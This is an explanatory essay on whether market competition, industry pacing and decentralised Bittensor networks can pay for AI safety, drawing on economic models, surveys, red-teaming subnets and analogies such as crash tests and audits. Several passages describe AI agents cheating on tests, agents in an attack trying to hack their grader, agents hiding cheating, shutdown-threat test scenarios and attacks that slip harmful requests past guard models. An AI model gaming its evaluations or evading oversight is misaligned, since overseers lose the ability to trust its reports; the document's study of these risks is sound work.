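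Klein and Leffler point out further weaknesses. The premium has to be higher if information about quality spreads poorly, if buyers forget, or if uninformed new buyers keep arriving, as they do in a market growing as fast as AI. And if buyers can't tell which firm made a faulty product, the whole industry loses their trust, so each firm lowers its quality. AI-written fraud has this problem, because the victim seldom knows which company's model wrote the message.

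Even if buyers quickly discover that a model has harmed people, this does not help unless they object to the harm. A fraudster who used the model has no reason to complain, and other customers will leave only if they care enough about strangers to give up a product that serves them well.

### Competing on safety

Reputation can make a seller keep its promises, but it doesn't determine how much safety the seller will promise. Tsoy calculates that amount for competing travel agencies that all rely on one provider's language model, leaving catastrophes out of the calculation.

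Tsoy measures safety by the amount of data that goes into training a model to avoid mistakes. If k is the total amount behind an agency's chatbot, mistakes add b/k^β to the cost of each sale, where b sets the size of the problem and the learning exponent β sets how quickly more data reduces it. Each unit of data costs λ. The last ingredient, A, is the profit that an agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit. The agency adds data until the next unit costs as much as it saves, which happens at

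k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

The provider's own safety training counts towards this total, so each agency buys only what is missing and buys nothing if the provider has supplied enough.

Consider three agencies with a learning exponent of 1 and a substitutability of 0.5, on a scale that runs from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for identical ones. Suppose also that the provider does too little safety training to displace the agencies' own. The safety level is then proportional to the square root of A, and A depends on whose gains one counts:

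| Gains that count | A, relative to an agency's sales | Safety level (agencies' choice = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Each agency's own profit | 1.11 | 100 |
| The whole industry's profit | 0.67 | 77 |
| Market welfare (industry profit plus consumers' gains from buying) | 1.33 | 110 |
| Market welfare minus direct harm to consumers | 2.33 | 145 |

The agencies choose about 29 percent more safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because two-fifths of what an agency gains by making fewer mistakes comes at the other agencies' expense and so adds nothing to the industry's total.

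But the agencies also choose about 9 percent less safety than is best for market welfare, because they ignore what consumers gain from lower prices. Market welfare excludes direct harm to consumers, such as a misled traveller's uncompensated losses. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix. If it is as large as the agencies' own costs from mistakes, and training reduces both at the same rate, the agencies choose 31 percent too little safety (last row of the table). If training cannot remove some of the harm, the shortfall is smaller, because safer chatbots also increase sales, which exposes more consumers to the remaining harm.

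Although competition in this model raises safety above what a cartel would choose, adding more competitors can lower it, because each agency then has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety training. If eight agencies share the market instead of three, each chooses about 23 percent less safety, again assuming that the provider contributes little.

The provider may invest too little as well, because it negotiates its fees only after it has spent the money on training. Suppose flat subscriptions bring it half of what a safer model is worth to the agencies, and its general-purpose data suit their work so poorly that 10,000 units are worth only 100 of an agency's own. If the agencies top up the training themselves, the provider does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would pay for more if they bargained together, but each negotiates separately.

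In that situation the agencies make up the shortfall, so their chatbots are no less safe, but all three pay for work that the provider could have done once. The chatbots become less safe if the provider should ideally have done more than the agencies would choose to do themselves. Making the provider share the agencies' existing liability would not help, because the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost. In Tsoy's model, an agency that switches to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, generally has a less safe chatbot, because it no longer benefits from training that a provider has paid for.

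### Where safety makes a better product

In Tsoy's analysis, extra safety training never makes a model less useful. Optimists argue that this is often roughly true because customers and safety researchers both want an assistant that follows instructions, doesn't invent facts and stops when told to. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Developers use it both to make models more helpful and to stop them giving toxic replies or unqualified advice.

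This overlap can change a company's decision. In the opening example of the untested model, a test cost 10 and was worth 6 to customers, so the company skipped it. If the test also finds flaws whose repair makes the product worth another 5 to customers, the company runs it, because the total value of 11 exceeds the cost of 10. The test then makes strangers safer too, even though nobody paid for their safety.

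What customers want and what safety requires probably overlap most for AI agents that work unsupervised. A company that asks an agent to fix its software does not want one that cheats on the tests or breaks into other people's servers. But customers can reward only the good behaviour they can observe, and an agent that hid its cheating well would look like a good product.

The interests of customers and outsiders conflict when safety means refusing a request, delaying a release or monitoring what users do. An obedient and reliable model is more useful to fraudsters as well as honest customers. Refusing a fraudster protects other people but loses a sale, and a model that refuses too readily annoys legitimate users, such as a biologist with an innocent question about a virus. A few more months of testing delay a product that customers want now.

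Some customers pay for chatbots that refuse harmful requests. A bank with a chatbot on its website wants it to refuse to discuss bomb-making, because an answer could end up in the news. But the bank is paying to protect its own reputation and has no reason to pay for refusals on another company's website. An AI company will do the safety work that improves its product anyway, so the dispute about competition is mainly about safety work that doesn't.

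### What buyers would pay

Customers might pay to avoid monitoring. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and asked each to choose between hypothetical subscriptions presented in pairs. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep the company from training its models on their conversations. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

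The survey presented human review as a privacy issue, and people might mind it less if they knew it caught criminals. Even so, a company whose staff read suspicious conversations to detect fraud would be adding a feature that many honest customers dislike.

Participants spent no money in making these choices, and their reported behaviour was rather different. More than 80 percent were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou attributes the gap to ignorance, since roughly 60 percent did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. People who did know used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, and this knowledge predicted tool use better than a one-point difference in concern on a five-point scale. But this is a correlation, and people who care about privacy may be more likely to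 look up the policy.

Zou also found that the more trusted assistant can have the smaller market share. Among 592 people who ranked both, 59 percent trusted Anthropic's Claude more than OpenAI's ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant of 58 percent of all users and Claude of 7 percent. Of those who used Claude, 76 percent placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of those who had only heard of it. Either using Claude builds trust in it, or people who already trust it are more likely to use it. If using it builds trust, a good reputation may spread too slowly to win over people who have never tried the product, and the premium in Klein and Leffler's model would have to be larger.

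*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of people's preferences about AI agents, found that people with greater trust in AI were more likely to say they would pay for such a service. But among people willing to pay, those with greater trust did not offer to pay significantly more. A trusted company may therefore earn its premium mostly through extra customers. Those customers would still work as a bond, because the company would lose them if they caught it cheating.

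An experiment with real money gives the optimists more support. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people shopped with the option of using a personalised AI assistant. The assistant raised their immediate earnings, but their data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then offer them a worse deal. Participants could later bid for a label guaranteeing that the next system would not leak their data. The auction's rules made it best to bid what the label was worth to them, and on average they bid more than its expected monetary value.

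The stakes were small, since each participant split a sum worth two dollars with the seller, and the label was perfectly reliable, which real labels are not. Erlei and colleagues also cite field experiments in which many consumers refused to pay even a modest premium for privacy. But another of their results suggests that honest sellers could benefit from better information. The threat to privacy put participants off the assistant when they knew only that the chance of a leak was between 10 and 50 percent, but not when they knew it was 30 percent.

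People also reveal their priorities when they rate answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first said what mattered to them in an AI model and then rated answers from 21 models. On average, they rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100, behind helpfulness (89.6), factual accuracy (88.7) and fluency (86.8). When they explained why they preferred a particular answer, safety again came fourth of seven qualities. Yet they rated their preferred answers higher on safety than on any other quality, so most of them probably saw little danger.

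People who prioritised a quality tended to favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on a text-based measure meant to capture it. Chen and colleagues think this may partly reflect how poorly such measures match what people have in mind. The same result would also be expected if buyers reward the impression of safety more than safety itself.

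There is less evidence about what businesses actually buy. *State of AI* (2026) examined usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Customers with important tasks kept using expensive models, which suggests, according to the study, that they will pay more for a model that is much better or more trusted. The study does not separate trust from quality, so customers may have paid more only because a model wrote better code. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares companies that host the same open-weight models. It found that 77.1 percent of default settings for choosing a host prioritised performance, such as speed, over the lowest price, so buyers evidently pay for qualities they can measure.

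These studies show some demand for protecting oneself, mostly one's privacy. None of them offered buyers a product that was less dangerous to strangers, or less likely to contribute to a catastrophe, at a higher price, so they leave open how much anyone would pay to protect other people.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the best-known version of the optimists' argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his company set out to show that a developer could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". He calls this a race to the top.

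The argument has two steps. First, a careful company must do well enough to show that companies can afford caution. Then customers, employees who would rather work somewhere careful, or governments that can now cite a working example must press its rivals to match it. The second step could protect people who are not customers even if customers care only about themselves, because employees and governments may care about others. It could also fail if rivals copy the visible parts of the careful company's practice and skip the expensive ones.

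By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought this was enough. He wrote that companies also had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

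He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that current models offer a lot to study, and that another year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, companies can now meet the condition Gan sets for delay, which is that safety researchers use the time well.

Amodei's plan has three steps, and only the first is something that a company can do alone:

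1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside inspectors the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some forms of such coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
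3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei presents pacing as a way of encouraging the race to the top, and embedded evaluators fit that description well. They let a careful company prove that it is careful, which could help expose cheats sooner. Proposing the other two steps amounts to conceding much of the pessimists' case, because if customers paid enough for caution, a company could slow down profitably without an agreement among rivals.

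In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower one. Anthropic's success is only weak evidence that a company with a reputation for caution can prosper, because customers may have chosen its models for their quality. According to Karpf, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal, as one would expect from leaders whose companies would slow down only if their rivals did.

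In November 2026, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of AI developers and the societies that govern AI. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. According to Mowshowitz, the proposed principles cover risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Laws of this kind would leave room for a race to the top, since companies could still compete to exceed the legal minimum.

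## The case for decentralised AI networks

Amodei's plan leaves most safety work to AI companies, with inspectors and perhaps governments checking on them. Supporters of decentralised AI networks want the work to be open to anyone and funded through a shared protocol. Two projects, Trishool and Aurelius, are trying this on Bittensor, a network that creates digital tokens and pays them out for AI work.

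### How Bittensor turns work into pay

Bittensor is divided into subnets, each of which is a contest in one task, such as running models for customers or finding ways to make them misbehave. It turns work into pay in five steps:

1. The subnet's owner defines the task and how to score it.
2. Miners, the participants who do the work, submit their answers.
3. Validators test the answers and score the miners. The protocol scales each validator's scores to add up to 1.
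4. The protocol combines the scores, giving more weight to validators with more stake, meaning tokens that they have locked up or that other holders have placed with them.
5. About every 72 minutes, unless the owner chooses a longer interval, the protocol pays out emissions, which are new tokens. By default, miners get 41 percent, validators and their backers 41 percent, and the owner 18 percent.

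Participants receive the subnet's own token, which they can exchange for Bittensor's main token, TAO, in a pool that the protocol runs. A new subnet creates one of its own tokens for participants every 12 seconds, so its miners share about 148 each round.

Bittensor combines validators' scores using a rule called Yuma Consensus. Its paper *Yuma Consensus* explains why an AI network needs such a rule. In a storage network, a cryptographic proof can show whether a computer stored the data. But the value of an AI model's answer is partly a matter of judgement, so it is hard to tell a validator who favours a friend's miner from one with unusual opinions.

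For each miner, the protocol finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded. It cuts any higher score down to that level. It then multiplies each validator's remaining score by that validator's stake, adds up the results and pays miners in proportion to their totals. In this example with invented numbers, validator C gives almost its whole score to miner 3:

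| | Stake | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A's scores | 40% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Validator B's scores | 35% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Validator C's scores | 25% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Highest score with half the stake behind it | | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Share of miners' pay without the cut | | 38.8% | 31.3% | 30.0% |
| Share of miners' pay with the cut | | 48.4% | 39.1% | 12.5% |

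The protocol cuts C's score from 0.90 to 0.10, and miner 3 loses more than half of its pay. C also loses pay, because a validator's pay depends on its scores after the cut. C holds a quarter of the stake, so it would earn a quarter of the validators' pay if it agreed with the others. If it keeps scoring this way, its share falls towards 6.25 percent. The fall is gradual because each round counts for only a tenth of the running average that determines validators' pay.

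All this assumes that honest validators hold most of the stake. If C held 60 percent, the protocol would treat A and B as the outliers, and miner 3 would collect 85 percent of the miners' pay.

The rule also treats a validator who is right before everyone else the same as a dishonest one. If miner 3 had discovered a dangerous flaw and only C recognised its importance, the protocol would still cut C's score. Yuma Consensus is therefore better suited to safety tests that any validator can rerun with the same result than to disputed judgements about risk.

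Disagreement among honest validators also weakens the protection. In Bittensor's simulations, honest participants with 60 percent of the stake could keep that share if they supplied at least 60 percent of the useful work. This requirement rose to 67 percent when scores varied by about 20 percent around their average, and to 73 percent when they varied by 40 percent.

### How subnets compete for emissions

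Bittensor also creates half a TAO every 12 seconds, or about 3,600 a day, and divides it among the subnets. This TAO mostly supports the market for each subnet's token, so it affects what miners' pay is worth. Bittensor's *Emissions* sets out the current rules, under which the protocol works out each subnet's share as follows:

- **Price.** It divides the subnet's token price, averaged over time, by the sum of all subnets' prices.
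- **Withheld pay.** It reduces that share by the proportion of miners' pay that the subnet withheld by directing it to accounts belonging to the subnet's owner. A subnet that withheld half of its miners' pay has its share halved before the protocol rescales all the shares.
- **The gate.** It multiplies the result, s, by 1/(1 + (θ/s)³), where θ is normally the 32nd-highest share, and rescales again.

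A subnet whose share equals θ keeps half of that share after the gate. A subnet with a share of 2θ keeps 89 percent, and one with a share of θ/2 keeps 11 percent. The subnet at 2θ therefore gets 32 times as much TAO as the subnet at θ/2, although its share before the gate was only four times as large.

Bittensor introduced the gate in July 2026 because unused subnets were diluting the income of those doing real work, according to Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026). At prices at the time, the gate cut the combined share of the 94 subnets below the bar from 38.4 to 12.5 percent and raised the top eight's from 32.8 to 52.7 percent. In a snapshot from 27 July, Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)* (2026) also counted 35 of 128 subnets that had dropped out before the gate applied because they had withheld all of their miners' pay.

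Nothing in this formula measures safety. A subnet that finds flaws in AI models gets more TAO only if demand for its token rises, whether because people expect customers to pay for its work or because they expect the price to rise. Its income also depends on rules that change often. According to Bittensor's *Emission*, the network divided emissions by flows of staked TAO from November 2025 until June 2026, when it went back to dividing them by price. It added the gate a month later and has since changed how it sets the bar.

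### What advocates expect from a network

Austin McCaffrey, the founder of Aurelius, sees much the same problem with competition as the pessimists do. In *Aurelius (Subnet 37) Analyzes the Case for Decentralized AI Alignment*, an interview in TAO Daily, a trade site that promotes Bittensor, he argues that companies sacrifice performance when they spend on safety, and that competition pushes them towards performance. He adds that a few laboratories using similar methods produce narrow, predictable tests. Elsewhere, he blames slow progress partly on conflicts of interest among developers who keep their models closed.

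The advocates' most convincing argument is that a network can recruit a variety of testers, including people whom no AI company employs. *6,000 Hours of Red-Teaming* (2026), by Astroware, the company behind Trishool, points out that a nurse will think of ways for a hospital's AI system to fail that would not occur to an engineer. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) When ten testers each have a one-in-ten chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one notices it is 65 percent if their chances are independent, but only 10 percent if they all think alike. The testers' independence shrinks, however, if they all use the same language model to write their tests.

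Paying for each fault also gives testers a reason to keep looking after an employer would have been satisfied. Emissions could fund research that no customer would pay for, such as the $10 million method in the earlier example, which every company wanted. Existing token holders would bear the cost, since new tokens dilute the value of old ones. But they need some reason to hold the token, and research that anyone can use for free doesn't provide one. A subnet may therefore choose to sell its findings to support its token price.

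Public records are another attraction. Aurelius aims to let anyone expose a model's failure and anyone else verify it. It plans for each record to include the prompt, the model's unaltered answer, the validators' scores and a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. Such records could strengthen the market for safety that Klein and Leffler describe, because sellers need a smaller premium to stay honest when buyers discover cheating sooner. But a public collection of prompts that defeat safeguards is also useful to criminals, at least until developers fix the flaws.

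The remaining arguments are about who controls safety work. A company's managers can cut its testing budget when a rival pulls ahead, but outside testers on a network could continue. McCaffrey also objects that a handful of laboratories decide what counts as safe behaviour. A network could give more people a say, though on Bittensor their influence is proportional to their stake.

Whether a network lacks an owner depends on how it works in practice. In *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, Mafrur (2025) reviewed the leading projects, including Bittensor, and concluded that many appear to copy the structure of centralised services and add token-based payment and voting. In May 2026, Bittensor gained a way to block emissions to unproductive subnets, and TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor’s Governance Evolution Matters* reports one commentator's objection that this centralises power. The same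 mechanism might let someone cut off a dangerous subnet, which would be impossible in a network with no central control.

### Trishool

Trishool is run by Astroware, an American company with staff in Dubai and Bengaluru. In Trishool's first phase, miners wrote test scenarios for Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, a researcher gives Petri a short instruction, an auditor model acts out the situation with the model being tested, and a judge model scores the transcript.

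The instructions that Trishool published with its code limit each miner to one submission a day and reject scenarios that closely resemble earlier ones. They describe two scoring methods. One uses Petri's average score across the models tested, which could reward a scenario that makes every model look bad. The other tests five models, one of them misaligned, and awards 1 point if the scenario identifies that model and 0 otherwise. The second method has a known right answer, although a useless scenario would still earn the point one time in five by chance.

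Validators run the tests themselves, but they send the results to Trishool's central platform, which returns the scores they submit to Bittensor. If they all submit the same scores, Yuma Consensus has no disagreement to resolve. Miners then depend on the platform's operator to calculate their pay fairly, much as contractors depend on a client.

Over ten weeks, Astroware set 32 challenges and recruited 392 people, including medical, legal and financial specialists. It cut roughly 40 percent of the candidate scenarios and published the remaining 200 for anyone to use. About 130 test AI agents working without supervision, and about 70 test AI in conversation with a user.

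Many of the scenarios come in pairs that differ in a single detail. In one scenario, an AI companion comforts a widow whose therapist thinks the conversations may be delaying her recovery. A contract says the AI will be shut down permanently if she starts therapy. In the paired version, the service continues whatever she decides, so researchers can see whether the threat of shutdown changes the AI's advice. This careful design makes the scenarios more useful than a list of prompts that happened to produce bad answers.

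The project's title implies about 30 hours of work for each published scenario. The project shows that a dispersed group can write usable tests, but not that it can write them better or more cheaply than a conventional team, because nobody gave such a team the same hours and compared the results. Astroware chose the topics. Conflicts between the interests of an AI system's operator and its users feature in 48 scenarios, while only 6 deal with models that hide what they can do. Astroware presents the project as a complement to the work of specialist research teams.

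Astroware offered the scenarios to Petri's maintainers, who do not seem to have added them. Petri started with 111 scenarios, and Anthropic (2026) added 70 in January. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, gives the total as over 170. With Astroware's 200, it would be over 370.

In Trishool's second phase, miners attack a guard model, a separate program that screens users' requests before the main model answers them. When a miner gets a harmful request past the guard, Astroware adds the attack to the training data for the next version. Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha* gives results on seven public benchmarks for the first guard trained this way. The guard's average F1, a score that combines the share of harmful requests it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.8654 out of 1. The existing model Astroware built it on scored 0.8576.

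Nearly four-fifths of that small gain came from one benchmark, where the guard still missed 37 percent of harmful requests, down from 43 percent. On another benchmark, the share of harmless requests it wrongly flagged rose from 8.6 to 10.5 percent. Astroware had also trained the guard on its proprietary data, so it is unclear from the comparison how much the miners contributed.

A later model from the Halo project did considerably better. *HaloGuard 1.0* (Sangameswaran, Preetham S and Lenin, 2026) reports the best performance of any open guard on tests in English and other languages, at roughly a tenth of the size of the leading alternatives. Its developers trained it on about 1.23 million prompts, according to *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, and anyone can download it. This is good evidence that a company with a subnet can build a competitive safety tool. Measuring what the network added would require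 training the same guard with and without the miners' discoveries.

The first reported customer is Chutes, another Bittensor subnet, which runs AI models for users. It put the guard into two of its chat products, according to TAO Daily's *Chutes Adopts Trishool’s Halo Guard in a Major Bittensor Product Deployment*. Chutes was receiving about a sixth of all Bittensor's emissions in July 2026, so its adoption of the guard is weak evidence of demand from buyers who have to earn their money elsewhere. TAO Daily's *Trishool (SN23) Partners with Velantris, Secures First Proof Point for Halo* reports a partnership with a company outside the network. Trishool has also joined a partner programme run by Anthropic, but this does not make Anthropic a customer.

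### Aurelius

Aurelius sells, or hopes to sell, data about how models fail. In its first design, miners write prompts that make an open-source model misbehave, for example by giving biased or false answers. They submit each prompt with the model's answer and a score from standard moderation software, and validators then rerun the prompt. This prevents miners from inventing answers, but it can't correct errors in the moderation software's scores, which may flag an insult yet miss a polite, plausible lie. McCaffrey planned to develop the project's own classifiers.

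A body called the Tribunate defines the scoring rules, adjusts the rewards and decides what goes into the final dataset, according to Aurelius. Validators therefore check the results independently but don't decide for themselves what counts as a fault. Aurelius publishes the code and the logic behind the scoring rules, and it intends to let the public take part in governance later.

Aurelius has also used another subnet to run a contest with less subjective scoring. Contestants try to steer Google's Gemma 3 model by adding a signal to its internal activity. According to Macrocosmos, which runs that subnet, a fixed version of Aurelius's open-source software scores every entry. It gives zero to answers that degenerate into repetition and rewards smaller interventions. Outsiders with the right hardware can repeat the calculation, which is the kind of check that advocates of public records want.

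More recently, the project has turned to simulated worlds in which AI agents face the consequences of how they treat one another. The theory is that a model trained on records of these simulations will learn to weigh others' interests alongside its own. Testing this would mean training two copies of a model, only one of them on the new data, and comparing their behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The data could fail to produce the intended behaviour even if the dataset were large and its records carefully checked.

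The intended buyers are AI developers who want an independent assessment of their models, and businesses worried about regulation or their reputation. In the interview, given soon after Aurelius launched on Bittensor, McCaffrey expected the first revenue within a year.

### Safety tools and safe AI

HaloGuard supports the claim that a network can help produce safety tools for others. Advocates often add a separate claim, that the AI models and agents a network pays for will be safe. TAO Daily's *Ventura Labs Hosts Nav Kumar, Discusses Trishool, AI Alignment, Subnet 23* describes Trishool as positioning itself as Bittensor's safety layer. But a subnet gets that protection only if its owner chooses to install it. The early Halo guard also screens only users' requests, so it would not stop an agent that caused harm while carrying out an innocent one.

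*The Bittensor standard*, Timo's essay in praise of the network, shows the gap between these claims. Yuma Consensus uses only scores and stake, whatever the scores measure. It would reward the most accurate detector of fraud and the most persuasive writer of fraudulent emails by the same rule. Miners can also use any method that produces a good score, including a secret one, so Gan's result, that rivals would stop racing if they all published their discoveries immediately, does not apply to them.

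Miners face much the same incentives as the companies that cut corners in the race models. If a validator measures only how quickly and accurately a model answers, a miner who removes a safeguard that slows the model down will earn more, and the score will not reflect the harm to outsiders. A subnet owner could make safety tests part of the scoring, and Timo notes that owners are free to impose their own conditions on participants. But if the safeguards make the subnet's product less attractive to customers, investors may prefer the token of a subnet without them, which would raise that token's price and the subnet's share of emissions.

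Having no owner can also make a dangerous model harder to stop. TAO Daily's *OpenAI’s Worst Nightmare Just Shipped using Bittensor* celebrates a model built with computing power from a Bittensor subnet and without the big cloud companies. A cloud company can close the account of a customer whose model proves dangerous. Manifold Labs, the company that operates the subnet, could presumably do the same. But if the computing power came from thousands of independent suppliers, each would have to refuse to provide it.

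## Can buyers and inspectors tell safe from unsafe?

A company that charges more for a careful model and a network that pays for safety tests both need someone who can recognise safety. George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) what can happen when buyers can't judge quality. Sellers of used cars know which ones are faulty, but buyers don't, so good and bad cars fetch the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, who keep them. The cars left for sale are then worse on average, and buyers offer even less.

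Suppose that a careful AI model costs 100 to supply and a careless one costs 60. Customers who could tell them apart would pay 120 for the careful model and 70 for the careless one, and both would sell. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay only for the average:

| Share of careful models | Price | Profit on a careful model | Profit on a careless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 110 | 10 | 50 |
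| 60% | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| 50% | 95 | −5 | 35 |

Careful sellers stay in the market only while they supply at least 60 percent of it. Careless sellers earn more whatever that share is, so newcomers will choose to be careless and the share will fall. Once the careful sellers leave, the price falls to 70, and buyers can no longer get the careful sellers' model, which costs 100 to supply and is worth 120 to them.

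A label that customers trusted would solve this problem, but whoever issues it can earn more from careless sellers than from careful ones. A careful seller that had left the market would pay up to 20 for the label, because it could then charge 120. A careless seller would pay up to 50, because the label would raise its price from 70 to 120.

### Grades that customers can see

Los Angeles County was already scoring restaurants' hygiene when a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens in late 1997. In January 1998 the county introduced grade cards for restaurant windows, with an A for scores of 90 or more, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the cards' effects in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), using differences in when cities within the county adopted them.

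Inspection scores rose, and customers began to respond to them. Jin and Leslie estimated that revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. They compared local hospital admissions for foodborne illness with those in the rest of California, and concluded that the cards had reduced admissions by 20 percent.

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed the health effect of restaurant grade cards in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The effect disappeared when they used better hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the cards were introduced, so illness there would have fallen anyway. Other southern counties showed the same apparent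 improvement without changing their grading.

Their criticism is about illness, not the revenue figures. Diners may therefore have favoured restaurants with better grades without becoming healthier. That could happen if inspectors rounded an 89 up to a 90, or if the score gave weight to faults that rarely make anyone ill. A safety score for AI could fail in the same way, by changing what people buy without reducing harm.

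Crash tests have a stronger link to the harm they are meant to prevent. The American government began publishing results in the late 1970s. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, began rating cars with a test that drives part of the car's front into a barrier at 40 miles an hour. At first few models earned the top rating of "good", but nearly all new models eventually did. According to the institute, a driver in a frontal crash is 46 percent less likely to die in a car rated "good" than in one rated "poor". Some of that gap could reflect differences between the drivers, such as how many wear seat belts.

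The effect on sales is harder to isolate, because a car's rating usually changes when its manufacturer redesigns it, and buyers may like the new design for other reasons. Manufacturers may have responded to the ratings before knowing whether they affected sales, since film of a crumpled car is bad publicity however many buyers it deters. A public score can therefore improve products even if most customers never look it up.

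Manufacturers also learned to pass the specific test. In 2012 the institute added a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier. Four years later, it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles, all rated "good" on the driver's side. Only one did equally well. Drivers were better protected, but buyers could learn very little from the rating about the safety of the front passenger seat.

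### Who checks the checkers

Inspectors can also be dishonest, as happened in the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They took 473 factories and randomly selected about half for a new system with these features:

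- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians remeasured a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much factories differ from one another).

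The researchers introduced the changes largely together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Two other cases help separate their effects.

In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Regulation restricted what garages could charge, so they had less scope to compete on price and could attract customers by being lenient instead. This was not an experiment, and garages in crowded areas may differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with drivers shopping for a pass. Competition probably made the inspections worse because drivers chose the inspector and wanted to pass, while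 the people breathing the fumes had no say.

Credit ratings show the effect of changing who pays. Investors use them to judge how likely a borrower is to default. In the early 1970s, the agency Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until 1974, when it too began charging issuers and its ratings rose to match.

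Competition did not correct this. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that when a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two leaders' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies for ratings on a huge scale. The official American inquiry reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Some of those ratings were honest mistakes, because the agencies' models did not allow for such a large fall in house prices. But an agency that had predicted the fall would have had to turn away much of its business.

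Crash testers have none of these conflicts, because no car manufacturer chooses or pays them. A rival laboratory could also repeat a crash test within weeks, and an auditor in Gujarat knew that a technician might remeasure a chimney's emissions soon afterwards. Nobody could recheck a mortgage rating so directly, and the errors came to light when borrowers defaulted, after the agency had collected its fee.

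### Models that recognise the test

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests without corrupting an inspector. It admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected when they were being tested and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers from West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

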